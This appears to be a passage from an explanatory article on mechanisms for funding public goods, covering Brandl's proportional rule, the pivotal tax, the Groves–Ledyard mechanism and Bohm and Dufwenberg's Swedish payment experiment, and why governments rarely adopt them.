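Brandl and colleagues propose letting people list every project they approve of. The state would then divide the money to maximise the product of people's benefits, each raised to the power of that person's contribution. They prove that an extra euro from any contributor adds at least a euro to the projects that person approves of. People can still gain by hiding their approval of a popular project, so that the rule sends more money to their other favourites. The rule also divides only the money people have already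 committed, so it does not determine how much a society should spend on public goods.

### Why governments rarely use these rules

The fraternities' figures suggest that one reason is that majority voting already got most decisions right, and the tax cost more than the improvement was worth. A finance ministry would also have to explain why some citizens owe money for changing a decision. Tideman and Tullock, who advocated the tax, themselves called it "bizarre".

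Unequal treatment is another obstacle. In the Swedish test, some municipalities paid up to 10,000 kronor for access that others got for 500. Bohm and Dufwenberg acknowledge that this can make such a test politically difficult, but they note that medical trials also treat seriously ill patients differently to learn what works.

Governments can also get an estimate more cheaply by asking people in a survey what they would pay, without charging them. Bohm and Dufwenberg attribute the popularity of such surveys to a demand for figures and a lack of alternatives that are both reliable and simple enough. Many economists think well-designed hypothetical questions give sufficient guidance. If they are right, a complicated tax would add little.

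Rules that rely on Nash equilibrium are harder for a government to use. For the Groves–Ledyard tax, it must set a penalty that suits how fast people's marginal values fall, and people may need dozens of rounds to reach equilibrium. Students in a laboratory can play fifty rounds in an afternoon, but a town that builds one bridge in a generation has no earlier rounds to learn from. Public television stations sometimes took months to agree on a season's programmes, even though they were professional buyers who did this regularly.

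Those who think the rules are still usable want to apply them selectively. Tideman's groups managed the pivotal tax without much trouble, and its cost falls as groups grow. Bohm would keep methods like his for when politicians have little idea what an expensive project is worth to the public. A random sample split into two groups is enough to estimate the range of that value, so he would not need to ask everyone.

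Bohm and Dufwenberg also see a political advantage in real payments. Hypothetical answers help only when most decision-makers already favour a project, because a capable opponent can dismiss them as cheap talk. Answers that cost people money are harder to dismiss. This argument is strongest for contested projects with large sums at stake. The temptation to misreport is also much greater in those projects than it was for a municipality deciding whether to spend 800 kronor on building statistics.
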